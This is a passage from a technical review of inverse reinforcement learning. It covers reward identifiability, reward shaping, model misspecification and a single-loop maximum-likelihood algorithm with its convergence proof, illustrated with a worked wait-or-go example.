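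The second theorem is more encouraging. Let D be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the demonstrator's policy from the assumed model at the true parameters θ⋆. If the log-likelihood of every action curves downwards in θ at a rate of at least c, the expected squared distance between the estimate and θ⋆ is at most 2D/c.

With unlimited data, the estimate minimises the average of −log π under the assumed model. That average is never below the demonstrator's entropy, and at θ⋆ it exceeds the entropy by exactly D, so θ⋆ scores at most D worse than the estimate. Because of the curvature, a point at distance d from the minimum scores at least cd²/2 worse, so the distance d between θ⋆ and the estimate satisfies d² ≤ 2D/c.

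The guarantee can be very weak. In wait-or-go, if a person has θ = 2 and γ = 0.5 and the observer assumes γ = 0.9, the divergence D is only 0.37, but the estimate of 11.5 has a squared error of about 89. If θ can lie anywhere between 0 and 12, the squared error can never be more than 144, but the theorem's bound exceeds 1,000 because the curvature is so slight at the top of the range. Hong and colleagues also show that when the discount factor is wrong, D is bounded by an amount proportional to the gap between the true and assumed discount factors. In this example that bound is 64, compared with the actual D of 0.37.

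The curvature condition can also fail in simple problems. In a three-by-three grid with two routes to a reward, Hong and colleagues found that "up" was the best move when θ was below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

Their experiments were more reassuring, since a smaller divergence went with a smaller error in the inferred reward throughout. On three small grids, simulated demonstrators underestimated a 30 per cent chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily, and the observer had to infer the value of a goal. In a lunar landing game, the observer had to infer the landing pad's location from the flights of a pilot who had false beliefs about the engine or too little training.

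They also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate these people, then blended it in growing proportions with a near-optimal policy to simulate a steadily improving model of humans. The error in the inferred position of the pad fell as the model improved. But each improvement moved the model directly towards the policy that imitated the people. If a psychologist corrects one bias in a model and overlooks another, the error may not fall. The experiment also inferred only one unknown number. Later theorems characterise exactly which mismatches each standard model can tolerate.

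More recent work focuses on specific limits of human thinking. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) deals with limited attention, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) with planning depth that varies by situation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers demonstrators who are still learning the task. If all we know is that their average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero, we can infer the preferred action in each state from their behaviour, but nothing general about the rest of their preferences. Assuming noisy optimality restores error bounds, but a demonstrator who fits that assumption exactly would have to already know the value of every action.

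### Can a reward function represent what people value?

All of this work assumes that the person has a reward function, however badly they pursue it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute that. One of their objections is that a reward that depends only on the present state and action cannot express the wish to keep a promise unless the state records the promise. Defenders of reward functions can add the history to the state, and some argue that any task an intelligent agent can accomplish amounts to maximising a reward. But a more flexible reward is harder to infer. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, a utility function over whole histories can fit this by assigning 1 to that exact sequence and 0 to every other, but we would learn nothing about the person's taste in fruit.

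A deeper objection is that some values may have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. A person may find neither option better and still not regard them as equally good. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

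Choices can reveal the difference. Suppose the person picks each country half the time, and still does when the prosperous one adds a small relocation grant. But the person nearly always takes the grant when choosing between the prosperous country with it and the same country without it. Under a soft-optimal model, the first two observations imply that the grant is worth nothing and the third implies that it is worth something, so no reward function over the three options fits all the choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that have found such incomplete preferences in people.

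Someone who wants to keep the reward function can still blame the half-and-half choices on a bias. The planner–reward theorem guarantees that some planner would produce those choices from that reward function, so behaviour alone can't settle the dispute. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead model a person as evaluating the options by several standards and weighing these against one another where possible before deciding. They accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. Harold Zurcher's decisions about bus engines were such a task.

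## From 2021: which rewards unlimited demonstrations can and cannot determine

The reward stays ambiguous even if the observer correctly models the person as soft-optimal, knows the temperature and the discount factor, and has a record long enough to give the exact probability of every action in every state. In wait-or-go, someone who gets 0 for waiting and 2 for going goes with probability 0.279. So does someone who loses 0.3 with every wait and loses 1 by going. The first person goes to gain a reward, while the second goes to avoid greater losses from waiting. If waiting also ended the episode, the first would go 88 per cent of the time and the second only 33 per cent.

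Economists had known about this ambiguity since the 1990s. For soft-optimal demonstrators in problems of any size, its exact extent became clear in 2021.

### Reward shaping

The two rewards above differ by an adjustment that engineers make on purpose. Learning is slow when a reward arrives only at the end of a task, so engineers often add smaller rewards along the way. These added rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated cyclist from 1998 that was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

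Klassen's simplified version has four positions in a row before a goal with a reward of 100, and every step has a reward of −1. If each step forward also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back give a total reward of 1, so the agent does best by moving back and forth forever without reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind of bonus that cannot cause this. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

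γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. If the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9 and there is no discounting, each step forward still earns an extra 3, but each step back now costs an extra 3. A step forward and back loses 2, as it did before anyone added a bonus.

The proof also works for soft-optimal policies. Let Q and V solve the soft value equations for the original reward, and subtract Φ(s) from both in every state. Under the new reward, the value of action a in state s is

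r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γE[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

so the lowered values solve the new equations. All actions in a state lose the same amount, which leaves their probabilities unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse for ordinary reward maximisation. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, any other change can make the agent behave worse in some environment.

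An engineer can therefore add shaping terms safely, though this also means that an observer cannot detect them from demonstrations. In wait-or-go, if the waiting state has a potential of 3 and the end of the episode has a potential of 0, the reward for waiting changes by 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3, from 0 to −0.3, and the reward for going changes by −3, from 2 to −1.

### Any value function gives a reward that fits

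Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the ambiguity is exactly this large. At temperature 1, rearranging the formula for the soft-optimal policy gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows the policy and the transition probabilities but not the soft value V. Now replace V with any function v of the state and use the formula to define a reward. If v is the value of the next state, each action is worth

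r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] = log π(a | s) + v(s).

The log of the sum of the exponentials of these numbers is v(s), because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the soft value equations for the new reward. Those equations have only one solution, so v is the soft value and the observed policy is the soft-optimal one. The rewards that fit perfectly are exactly those given by some choice of v.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so only k − 1 of them are independent. This gives n(k − 1) constraints on nk unknowns, which leaves n free.

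Cao and colleagues demonstrated this on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. The reward has 50 values, one for each state and action, and the policy leaves 10 degrees of freedom undetermined. They took the demonstrator's exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95 and searched for a reward from six random starting points. The learned rewards reproduced the policy's probabilities with errors on the order of 0.0001, but they did not match the true reward.

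Setting v to zero everywhere gives the reward log π(a | s). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that maximising the surrogate objective over rewards of this form is equivalent to behavioural cloning, even on finite data. A reward can therefore explain every demonstration without containing any information beyond the policy itself.

### Which uses the ambiguity affects

Someone using a reward may not need to know which of the rewards that fit the data is correct. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) compares the changes to a reward that would not affect the data from a given source with the changes that would not affect a given application. If every change of the first kind is also of the second kind, the data are good enough for that application, however many rewards fit.

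Ranking policies in the original environment passes this test. Along any sequence of states the shaping terms cancel except for −Φ at the start, so shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that any fitting reward, including log π, therefore gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. The result assumes that the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. The table compares three rewards that fit wait-or-go:

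| Rewards for "wait" and "go" | Probability of "go" | "Go at once" minus "wait for ever" | Probability of "go" if γ = 0.5 | Probability of "go" if waiting ends the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0.279 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| −0.3 and −1 | 0.279 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| −0.33 and −1.28 (log π) | 0.279 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

If a hospital's doctors are soft-optimal, it can use any of the fitting rewards to compare two rules for prescribing its existing drugs. But it can't use just any fitting reward to predict how the doctors would prescribe a drug that changes the course of the disease. People also can't pick just any fitting reward and interpret the reward itself, for example to learn whether the person likes going.

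### A second environment or discount factor

More data can help if it comes from different circumstances. Let w be the reward for waiting and θ the reward for going. The original behaviour places the rewards on the line θ = 2 + 10w. Suppose the observer also sees someone with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5, who goes 69 per cent of the time. That gives a second line, θ = 2 + 2w. The lines cross only at w = 0 and θ = 2, so the two records determine both rewards. Watching the first person in a setting where waiting ends the episode would also determine both rewards, because it gives the line θ = 2 + w, which crosses the original line at the same point.

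Cao and colleagues proved that, in general, two decision problems with the same states and actions determine the reward up to a constant if the only shaping they share is adding a constant to every reward. In a problem that never ends, behaviour alone cannot determine that constant, because adding it changes the value of every policy by the same amount. In wait-or-go, behaviour determines the constant too, because going stops the rewards.

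Demonstrations in a new environment add information about the reward exactly when the remaining candidate rewards predict different behaviour there. Suppose the second demonstrator has a discount factor of 0.95, and each wait has a 5.3 per cent chance of ending the episode. The chance of continuing and the discount factor multiply to 0.9, so this person behaves exactly like the original demonstrator under every pair of rewards. Watching them adds no information, but the ambiguity does no harm here because all the fitting rewards predict their behaviour correctly.

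When Cao and colleagues added the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.25 to their 10-state experiment, all six searches came close to the true reward, up to a constant. The remaining errors were about a tenth as large as before, and the researchers attributed them to the optimiser.

With real data, the two problems should also be very different. Suppose the observer knows the original frequency exactly but overestimates the second by one percentage point. If the second discount factor is 0.5, the estimate of θ rises from 2 to 2.1. If it is 0.89, the two lines are almost parallel and the estimate rises to 3.8. Cao and colleagues likewise note that in larger problems the system of equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data do not cause large errors in the solution.

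It therefore matters how a guarantee measures error in the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour weight each direction of error by how sharply the objective curves in that direction. Even a large error counts as zero where the objective is flat, as it is along θ = 2 + 10w. A small error by this measure ensures good predictions for the environment that produced the demonstrations. The reward transfers to new dynamics only if the demonstrations also make the objective curve in every direction that affects behaviour under those dynamics.

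All of this assumes that the observer knows both discount factors. If the person who goes 69 per cent of the time really has a discount factor of 0.5 but the observer believes it is 0.8, the second line becomes θ = 5.55 + 5w. It crosses the first line at w = 0.71 and θ = 9.10, and these rewards fit both records perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found the same problem in a small test domain. With two demonstrators, every pair of discount factors the researchers tried had exactly one matching reward, up to a constant, and about 40 per cent of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks. In the full versions of their test domains, only the correct discount factors could explain all the demonstrators at once.

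A demonstrator who makes no mistakes reveals less about the reward than a soft-optimal one, even when observed in several environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that rescaling the reward does not change what such a demonstrator does. According to Cao and colleagues, observing the demonstrator in suitably chosen environments can determine a state-only reward up to its scale and an additive constant. A soft-optimal demonstrator's mistakes also reveal the scale, but only relative to a temperature that the observer has to assume.

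### Watching someone approach a deadline

One environment can be enough to determine the rewards if the demonstrator has a fixed number of decisions and the rewards stay the same throughout. With one decision left in wait-or-go, the log-odds of going are θ − w. With two left, waiting also brings the chance to choose again, which is worth 0.9 log(eʷ + e^θ). A demonstrator with rewards of 0 for waiting and 2 for going goes 88 per cent of the time at the last decision and 52 per cent at the one before. With rewards of −0.3 and 1.7, the demonstrator still goes 88 per cent of the time at the last decision, but 59 per cent at the one before. The two frequencies together therefore determine w and θ.

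The economists' results on known final dates were more pessimistic because they let utilities change from one period to the next.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) analyzes when unlimited demonstrations determine the reward, assuming deterministic transitions and a known starting state. The observer can always learn each path's total reward, up to a constant, because a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This relation is exact because the paper does not discount the entropy bonus. Learning the reward of each action in each state is harder, because the observer must solve for the individual rewards from these totals.

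Whether that is possible depends on a graph with one node for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. When every node can reach every other, a long enough horizon determines all the rewards, up to a constant, if and only if the graph is aperiodic, which means that no number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. An equivalent condition is that, from some possible starting pair, every pair can be reached in exactly the same number of steps, T₀. A horizon of 2T₀ is then long enough.

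A maze fails the test if it is laid out like a chessboard, with every move leading from a white square to a black one or back. If the rewards on white squares rise by c and those on black squares fall by c/γ, the totals of all paths from the same start change by the same amount, so behaviour does not change. Letting a mouse stay where it is creates a cycle of length 1 and removes the problem. To infer what a mouse values, Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists to build a maze in which it can stay still.

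Random transitions can prevent the method from recovering the reward, however long the horizon is. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the others. The agent cannot influence where it goes next, so it chooses actions at random, as it would if all states had the same reward.

Cao and colleagues extended the positive result to random transitions in which the actions give enough control. The result holds if the conditions on cycles are met, the observer knows the reward at the end, and each state has at least as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. In *Learning true objectives* (2024), Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues later gave linear-algebra conditions for several kinds of identifiability in problems with a fixed horizon.

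### What anchor actions and state-only rewards assume

An observer with only one environment and no deadline has to assume something about the reward. An anchor action has a known reward g(s) in every state. Putting this action into Cao and colleagues' formula gives

v(s) = g(s) − log π(anchor | s) + γE[v(s′)],

where s′ is the state that follows the anchor action. This is an ordinary linear equation for the value of always taking the anchor action, and it has exactly one solution. In wait-or-go, with "wait" as the anchor and g = 0, it is the equation that gave θ = 2 in Hotz and Miller's method.

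The calculation is easy, but the assumption can be very strong. A medical study might use "no treatment" as the anchor and give it a reward of 0 in every state. Taken literally, this means that an untreated patient in severe pain is as well off that day as one who feels fine. All the harm of the illness must then appear in the rewards of the treatments or in later states.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises the anchor to any known weighted average of the rewards in each state. This helps when no single action has an obvious reward, or when the demonstrator rarely takes the anchor action. The choice still affects predictions:

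| Assumption | "Wait" | "Go" | Probability of "go" if waiting ends the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" is worth 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| "Go" is worth 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.55 |
| The two rewards average 0 | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.59 |

Measured outcomes can sometimes replace the assumption. Suppose a second dataset records how well things turned out in each state under the observed behaviour, without recording the actions. This gives the average reward in each state, weighted by the demonstrator's action probabilities. In wait-or-go that average is 0.279 × 2 = 0.558, and the only point on the line θ = 2 + 10w with this average is w = 0. But the outcomes must measure the reward the demonstrator was pursuing, so survival rates would not be enough if the doctors also cared about pain.

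A state-only reward is a different kind of assumption, because the data can contradict it. If the reward does not depend on the action, it drops out when we compare two actions a and b in the same state:

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = γ(E[v(s′) | a] − E[v(s′) | b]).

Suppose one action leads to state X, another to state Y, and a third to X or Y on the toss of a fair coin. If the reward depends only on the state, the log-probability of choosing the toss must be the average of the log-probabilities of the other two actions. Someone who picks X four times in seven and Y once in seven must then pick the toss twice in seven. If they pick it less often, perhaps because they dislike gambling, no state-only reward fits their choices. With only two actions in one state, such as wait or go, the choices can't test whether the reward is state-only.

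Cao and colleagues also corrected the condition under which a state-only reward is identifiable. The chain of links between states that Fu and colleagues required in 2017 is necessary and sufficient if transitions are deterministic, or if they are random but meet the same requirement on independent actions as before. The reward is then unique up to a constant, provided the true reward is state-only.

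### When the wrong model still gives a usable reward

Similarly, a mistake in the model of the demonstrator does no harm if it changes the inferred reward only in ways that the application can tolerate. Skalse and Abate study both questions together in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Three common mistakes have very different consequences when the aim is to find the best policy for the original environment.

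If the observer assumes the wrong temperature, λ′ instead of the true λ, the formula for the reward gives λ′/λ times the true reward, plus shaping terms. Neither the scaling nor the shaping terms change which policy is best.

Assuming the wrong kind of randomness may or may not lead the observer to the wrong policy. The older action-based model assumes perfect play after the present action, and under it the most frequent action in each state is always the best one. The inferred reward therefore leads to the right policy if the demonstrator's most frequent actions really are the best, whatever their exact frequencies. But a soft-optimal person with a reward of 2 waits 72 per cent of the time, partly to keep collecting randomness bonuses. With waiting fixed at 0, an observer using the action-based model infers that going is worth −0.95 and concludes that the person should never go.

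The opposite mistake, assuming that an action-based demonstrator is soft-optimal, is milder here. With a reward of 2, the demonstrator goes 55 per cent of the time, because going is worth 2 and waiting one step is worth 1.8. The observer infers a reward of about 7.4, which is far too large, but the optimal policy for that reward is still to go at once.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can reverse the sign of an inferred reward. For example, assuming 0.5 instead of 0.9 changed the reward for going from 2 to −0.62. The resulting error is generally not a shaping term for the true problem, and no amount of data from the same environment would correct it, because the wrong model fits the observed behaviour perfectly.

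### Choosing one reward from the feasible set

People sometimes have to act in new circumstances when no second environment, measured outcome or credible assumption is available. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing approaches by how they treat the feasible set, the set of all rewards that fit the demonstrations. Most algorithms return an arbitrary reward from this set and work well only if it resembles the true reward. A cautious method minimises the largest possible loss over the set, which is hard to compute and requires a limit on the size of the rewards. A third group averages over the set.

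Bayesian methods often average over rewards by treating all those between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli showed that this favours some policies over others before anyone has seen the demonstrations. They instead limit the soft value and the advantage (Q − V) of each action, which gives equal weight to every policy in which no action is too rare. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the average of the rewards that fit the demonstrations is then log π(a | s), up to scale and a constant. For a demonstrator who is always optimal, the average in the states visited is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for any other.

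These rewards come from assuming the demonstrator never looks ahead. The second is also one of the degenerate rewards in the planner–reward theorem. Planning with either gives an optimal policy for the original environment if the model of the demonstrator is correct. In a new environment, the resulting policy mostly repeats the demonstrator's actions, as Lazzati and Metelli found on a 10-by-10 grid where they reversed the effect of the arrow keys. Repeating the actions is reasonable if they matter in themselves, but not if the demonstrator chose them for where they led.

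In wait-or-go, the method of averaging can change which action the agent chooses. Suppose the environment changes so that waiting ends the episode, and the agent must choose the better action. On the line θ = 2 + 10w, going is better whenever w is above −0.22, so the original behaviour does not determine which action is better. Averaging over the rewards between −1 and 1 gives −0.2 for waiting and 0 for going, so the agent goes. Lazzati and Metelli's average gives −0.33 for waiting and −1.28 for going, so the agent waits. If the true rewards are 0 for waiting and 2 for going, the agent earns 0 instead of 2 by waiting. Under the cautious method, the agent goes, because with rewards between −1 and 1 it could lose at most 0.7 by going but up to 1.1 by waiting. Lazzati and Metelli's equal weighting applies only to policies in the original environment, and they show that it may fail in a new one.

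Other methods select a reward with a particular structure. Belomestny and colleagues select a unique one by a least-squares criterion. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) consider rewards that may change over time. The ambiguity is larger in this setting because every time step has its own free value function. They choose the reward that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the final step, extending each interval for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour. They proved that it always finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. To find rewards that combine as few features as possible, they minimise the rank of a matrix. This problem is harder, so they approximate it with a convex one.

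If the reward doesn't need to change to fit the demonstrations, the first rule amounts to Kim and colleagues' assumption of a constant reward, and under their conditions it recovers the true reward up to a constant. But if a worker's dislike of effort grows a little every hour, the rule will select a reward with a few sudden changes whenever one also fits the demonstrations.

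## 2022–2025: a single-loop algorithm with a finite-time guarantee

f-IRL saved computation by training the policy only briefly between reward updates, but nobody had proved that this converges. In 2022, Zeng and colleagues took a similar shortcut with the likelihood objective and proved that their algorithm converges. It alternates between improving the policy once and adjusting the reward once. This takes a single loop because the algorithm doesn't use an inner loop to find the best policy for each reward.

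### One round of the algorithm

The algorithm starts from any reward parameters θ₀ and any policy π₀. Round k has five steps:

1. Evaluate the current policy. Compute Qₖ(s, a), the value under the current reward of taking action a in state s and following πₖ afterwards, with entropy bonuses included.
2. Improve the policy, by making πₖ₊₁(a | s) proportional to exp(Qₖ(s, a)) in every state.
3. Pick one demonstration.
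4. Simulate one sequence of states and actions with the new policy.
5. Add up γᵗ∇r(sₜ, aₜ; θₖ) along each of the two sequences, subtract the model's total from the demonstrator's, and move θ by α times the difference.

If the reward were held fixed, repeating steps 1 and 2 would lead to the soft-optimal policy. Each repetition is the same calculation as one round of the Newton method that Rust used for the inner problem. Rust used several rounds for every guess at the costs, while the single-loop algorithm uses one.

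Step 5 follows the gradient of the likelihood, but uses single sequences instead of averages and the policy πₖ₊₁ instead of the soft-optimal policy, which the algorithm doesn't have.

The second substitution can do real damage at the start. Take wait-or-go with a demonstrator who has θ = 2, and start from θ = 0 and a policy that goes 90 per cent of the time. Under that policy the soft value is only 0.357, so waiting is worth 0.32 and going is worth 0. The improved policy goes with probability 1/(1 + e^0.32) ≈ 0.42, still far above the soft-optimal 0.165. The table continues the calculation with α = 1, using average frequencies in place of single sequences:

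| Round | θ | Probability of "go" after step 2 | Soft-optimal probability for this θ | Gradient used | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.165 | −0.084 | +0.131 |
| 2 | −0.084 | 0.215 | 0.160 | +0.063 | +0.139 |
| 3 | −0.021 | 0.167 | 0.164 | +0.127 | +0.133 |
| 4 | 0.106 | 0.171 | 0.171 | +0.122 | +0.122 |

In round 1 the model goes too often because its policy is out of date, and the algorithm lowers the reward for going when it should raise it. By round 4 the policy is up to date and the two gradients agree to three decimals.

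Individual steps are noisier than the averages in the table. If the demonstration is "wait, wait, go" and the simulated agent goes immediately, θ changes by 0.81 − 1 = −0.19, even in a round where the average change is positive.

### Why the policy needs no derivative

Most bilevel problems are harder than this. Suppose the outer problem maximises F(θ, y(θ)), where y(θ) is the y that maximises some other function G(θ, y). By the chain rule,

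dF/dθ = ∂F/∂θ + (dy/dθ)ᵀ ∂F/∂y.

The derivative dy/dθ describes how the inner solution shifts when θ changes. Differentiating the inner condition ∂G/∂y = 0 gives

dy/dθ = −(∂²G/∂y²)⁻¹ ∂²G/∂y∂θ,

so an algorithm has to solve a linear system in the second derivatives of G, or approximate its solution. A policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,096 weights between those layers alone, which gives a matrix of more than 16 million second derivatives.

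ML-IRL avoids all this because both of its problems concern the same quantity. Zhang and colleagues write the surrogate objective as

L̂(θ) = min over π of L̂(θ, π), where L̂(θ, π) = E_data[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)] − E_π[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ; θ) + H(π(· | sₜ)))],

and E_data averages over the recorded demonstrations. The policy minimises exactly the expression that the reward parameters maximise, so at the minimum the second term of the chain rule is zero.

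A different measure of fit would bring it back. If an observer of wait-or-go chose θ to minimise the squared gap between the model's probability of going, p, and the demonstrator's, the gradient would contain dp/dθ. Since p = exp(θ − V) and dV/dθ is the discounted frequency of going, dp/dθ = p(1 − dV/dθ), which is 0.279 × (1 − 0.795) ≈ 0.057 at θ = 2. This derivative is easy to compute when there is only one state, but not when the reward is a neural network.

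The term vanishes only at the soft-optimal policy. A small error in the policy changes the value of L̂(θ, π) only to second order, but it changes the gradient with respect to θ to first order. This is why the gradient had the wrong sign in round 1, and the convergence proof is mostly about limiting this error.

### The assumptions and the theorem

Zeng and colleagues assume that the environment "mixes" under any policy, meaning that wherever an agent starts, the distribution of its state approaches one long-run distribution at a geometric rate. Wait-or-go fails this condition as it stands, because the agent never returns from the end of the episode. The chessboard maze also fails it, because you can always tell from the colour of the mouse's square whether the mouse has made an odd or even number of moves.

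They also assume the reward is smooth in its parameters. The gradient ∇r has length at most L_r, and between any two parameter settings it changes by at most L_g times the distance between them. A weighted sum of bounded features satisfies this with L_g = 0. Finally, they assume step 1 computes Qₖ exactly.

Let K be the number of rounds, chosen in advance, and set the step size to α = α₀/K^σ for some α₀ > 0 and some σ between 0 and 1. The theorem bounds two averages over the K rounds:

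average of E[max |log πₖ₊₁ − log π_θₖ|] = O(K⁻¹) + O(K^−σ)

average of E[‖∇L(θₖ)‖²] = O(K^−σ) + O(K^(σ−1)) + O(K⁻¹)

The maximum is over all states and actions, and O(K^−σ) means at most a constant times K^−σ. Small steps help the policy track the changing reward, but they slow the reward's progress, which produces the term O(K^(σ−1)). Setting σ = 1/2 balances the two effects, and both averages then shrink like K^(−1/2).

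The theorem doesn't require the demonstrator to be soft-optimal. It would still hold if the demonstrator were Alice, who leaves a tedious task until the last day, but the algorithm would converge to a reward that misdescribes her preferences.

In the 2022 version, each round draws a new demonstration from the demonstrator. In the 2024 journal version, Zeng and colleagues instead draw from a fixed set of recorded demonstrations and prove the corresponding result for the surrogate objective.

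### How the proof works

Let eₖ be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between Qₖ and the soft-optimal values for θₖ. Because both policies are exponentials of their Q values, their log-probabilities differ by at most 2eₖ. The proof therefore tracks eₖ from one round to the next:

eₖ ≤ γeₖ₋₁ + 2L_q‖θₖ − θₖ₋₁‖, with L_q = L_r/(1 − γ).

One policy improvement multiplies the old gap by γ or less. Changing the reward then widens the gap in two ways, since it alters both the value of the current policy and the soft-optimal value, each by at most L_q per unit of change in θ. No reward step is longer than 2αL_q, because each of the two sums in step 5 is at most L_r/(1 − γ). Hence

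eₖ ≤ γeₖ₋₁ + 4αL_q².

The starting error dies away geometrically, and what remains is at most 4αL_q²/(1 − γ), which is proportional to the step size.

This is an instance of two-timescale stochastic approximation, a general method for running two coupled updates, one of which must be fast enough that the other is nearly still by comparison. Here the policy error shrinks by a fixed factor each round while the reward moves in steps of order K^(−1/2), so the policy stays close to the soft-optimal one. Actor–critic methods in reinforcement learning, which alternate between improving a policy and improving an estimate of its value, use the same idea.

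The rest of the proof follows the likelihood itself. The bias in the gradient is at most a constant times eₖ, by a lemma that limits how much the states an agent visits can change when its policy changes a little. The gradient of L also can't change abruptly. Together these facts imply that a round raises the expected value of L by at least

α‖∇L(θₖ)‖² − αC₁eₖ − C₂α²

for some constants C₁ and C₂. But L is never above zero, because it is a discounted sum of log-probabilities, so its total rise over all K rounds can't exceed −L(θ₀). Adding up the rounds and dividing by αK gives

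average of ‖∇L‖² ≤ −L(θ₀)/(αK) + C₁ × (average of eₖ) + C₂α, in expectation.

With α proportional to K^(−1/2), every term on the right is of order K^(−1/2) or smaller.

### What the rate means

In Zeng and colleagues' summary of the theorem, the algorithm reaches an ε-approximate stationary point in O(ε⁻²) steps. Here ε is the average *squared* length of the gradient, so making it ten times smaller takes up to 100 times as many steps. Measured by the length of the gradient itself, the rate is ε⁻⁴, and a tenfold reduction takes up to 10,000 times as many steps.

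Ordinary stochastic gradient ascent on a smooth function has the same K^(−1/2) rate when its gradient estimates are unbiased. Leaving the inner problem unsolved therefore doesn't worsen the algorithm's dependence on K, though it does worsen the constants.

Those constants can be enormous. The proof's bound on the gradient bias multiplies the step size by √(|S||A|)/(1 − γ)⁵, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ alone is 10 billion. With α₀ fixed, the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy can grow in proportion to the number of state–action pairs. Rust's bus problem has 180 such pairs. The seven-joint arm has at least 10¹⁴ when each quantity is cut into ten intervals, and if the states are continuous the bound is infinite. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on the number of states and actions. They expect that an analysis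 with approximate value functions would reduce it but add an error term, and they leave that analysis to future work.

The bound also applies to an average over rounds, so the last θ might be worse than most. If a round is picked at random, its expected squared gradient equals that average. Zeng and colleagues instead pick the round with the smallest gradient, which is at least as good, but a user would have to estimate that gradient from many simulated sequences.

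### What a stationary point leaves open

With linear rewards, the surrogate objective is concave, so any point with zero gradient is a best fit. Zeng and colleagues note that the likelihood Rust maximised is not concave for one of the groups of buses. They prove that if rewards are linear and the analyst knows the reward of an anchor action in every state, the best fit is unique and the algorithm's estimate converges to it. This result also requires that different weights always give different rewards, a condition they don't spell out. The condition fails if two features are identical, because weight can then move from one to the other without changing the reward.

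Even then, the theorem bounds the gradient, not the error in θ. In wait-or-go near θ = 2, the gradient changes by only about 0.046 per unit of θ, so a squared gradient of 0.0001 still allows an error of about 0.22 in θ.

For neural networks and other nonlinear rewards, the theorem guarantees much less. In the earlier example with a reward of θ² for going, a search that starts at θ = 0 satisfies the theorem because the gradient is zero in every round, but its fit never improves. The proof doesn't rule out similar points in a network with thousands of weights, and even a good fit would leave the shaping terms undetermined.

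### From the theorem to a robot

Robot simulators don't provide exact Q values, and the journal version begins to address this by allowing the estimate of Qₖ to be wrong by up to ε_app for any state-action pair. The bounds on both averages then gain a term of order ε_app, which more rounds can't reduce.

The proof allows an error of ε_app in each round to build up to 2γε_app/(1 − γ)² in the values. With γ = 0.99, value estimates accurate to 0.01 everywhere guarantee only that the log-probabilities are within about 400 of the correct ones. Errors need not build up this much in practice, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

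In the experiments, Zeng and colleagues replaced steps 1 and 2 with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method for continuous actions that trains one neural network to estimate Q and another as the policy. Each round ran ten episodes of this training, starting from the previous round's networks. The algorithm then compared five simulated sequences with sequences from the demonstrator and updated the reward network once.

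This differs from the analysed algorithm in almost every respect that the proof uses. The actions are continuous. The reward network has two hidden layers of rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and grows without limit as the weights grow, so it violates both smoothness conditions. The reward update used Adam, which rescales each parameter's step, instead of taking a plain gradient step. f-IRL's experiments also used ten episodes of training per reward update, so in practice the new method differs from f-IRL mainly in its gradient.

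### Results on simulated robots

The tests used five simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with demonstrations that the f-IRL researchers had published. Zeng and colleagues ran their method once with a reward that depends on the state and action, and once with a reward that depends only on the state. The state-only version needs no record of the demonstrator's actions, because only states enter the sums in step 5. These are the average scores over six random seeds, with a single demonstration:

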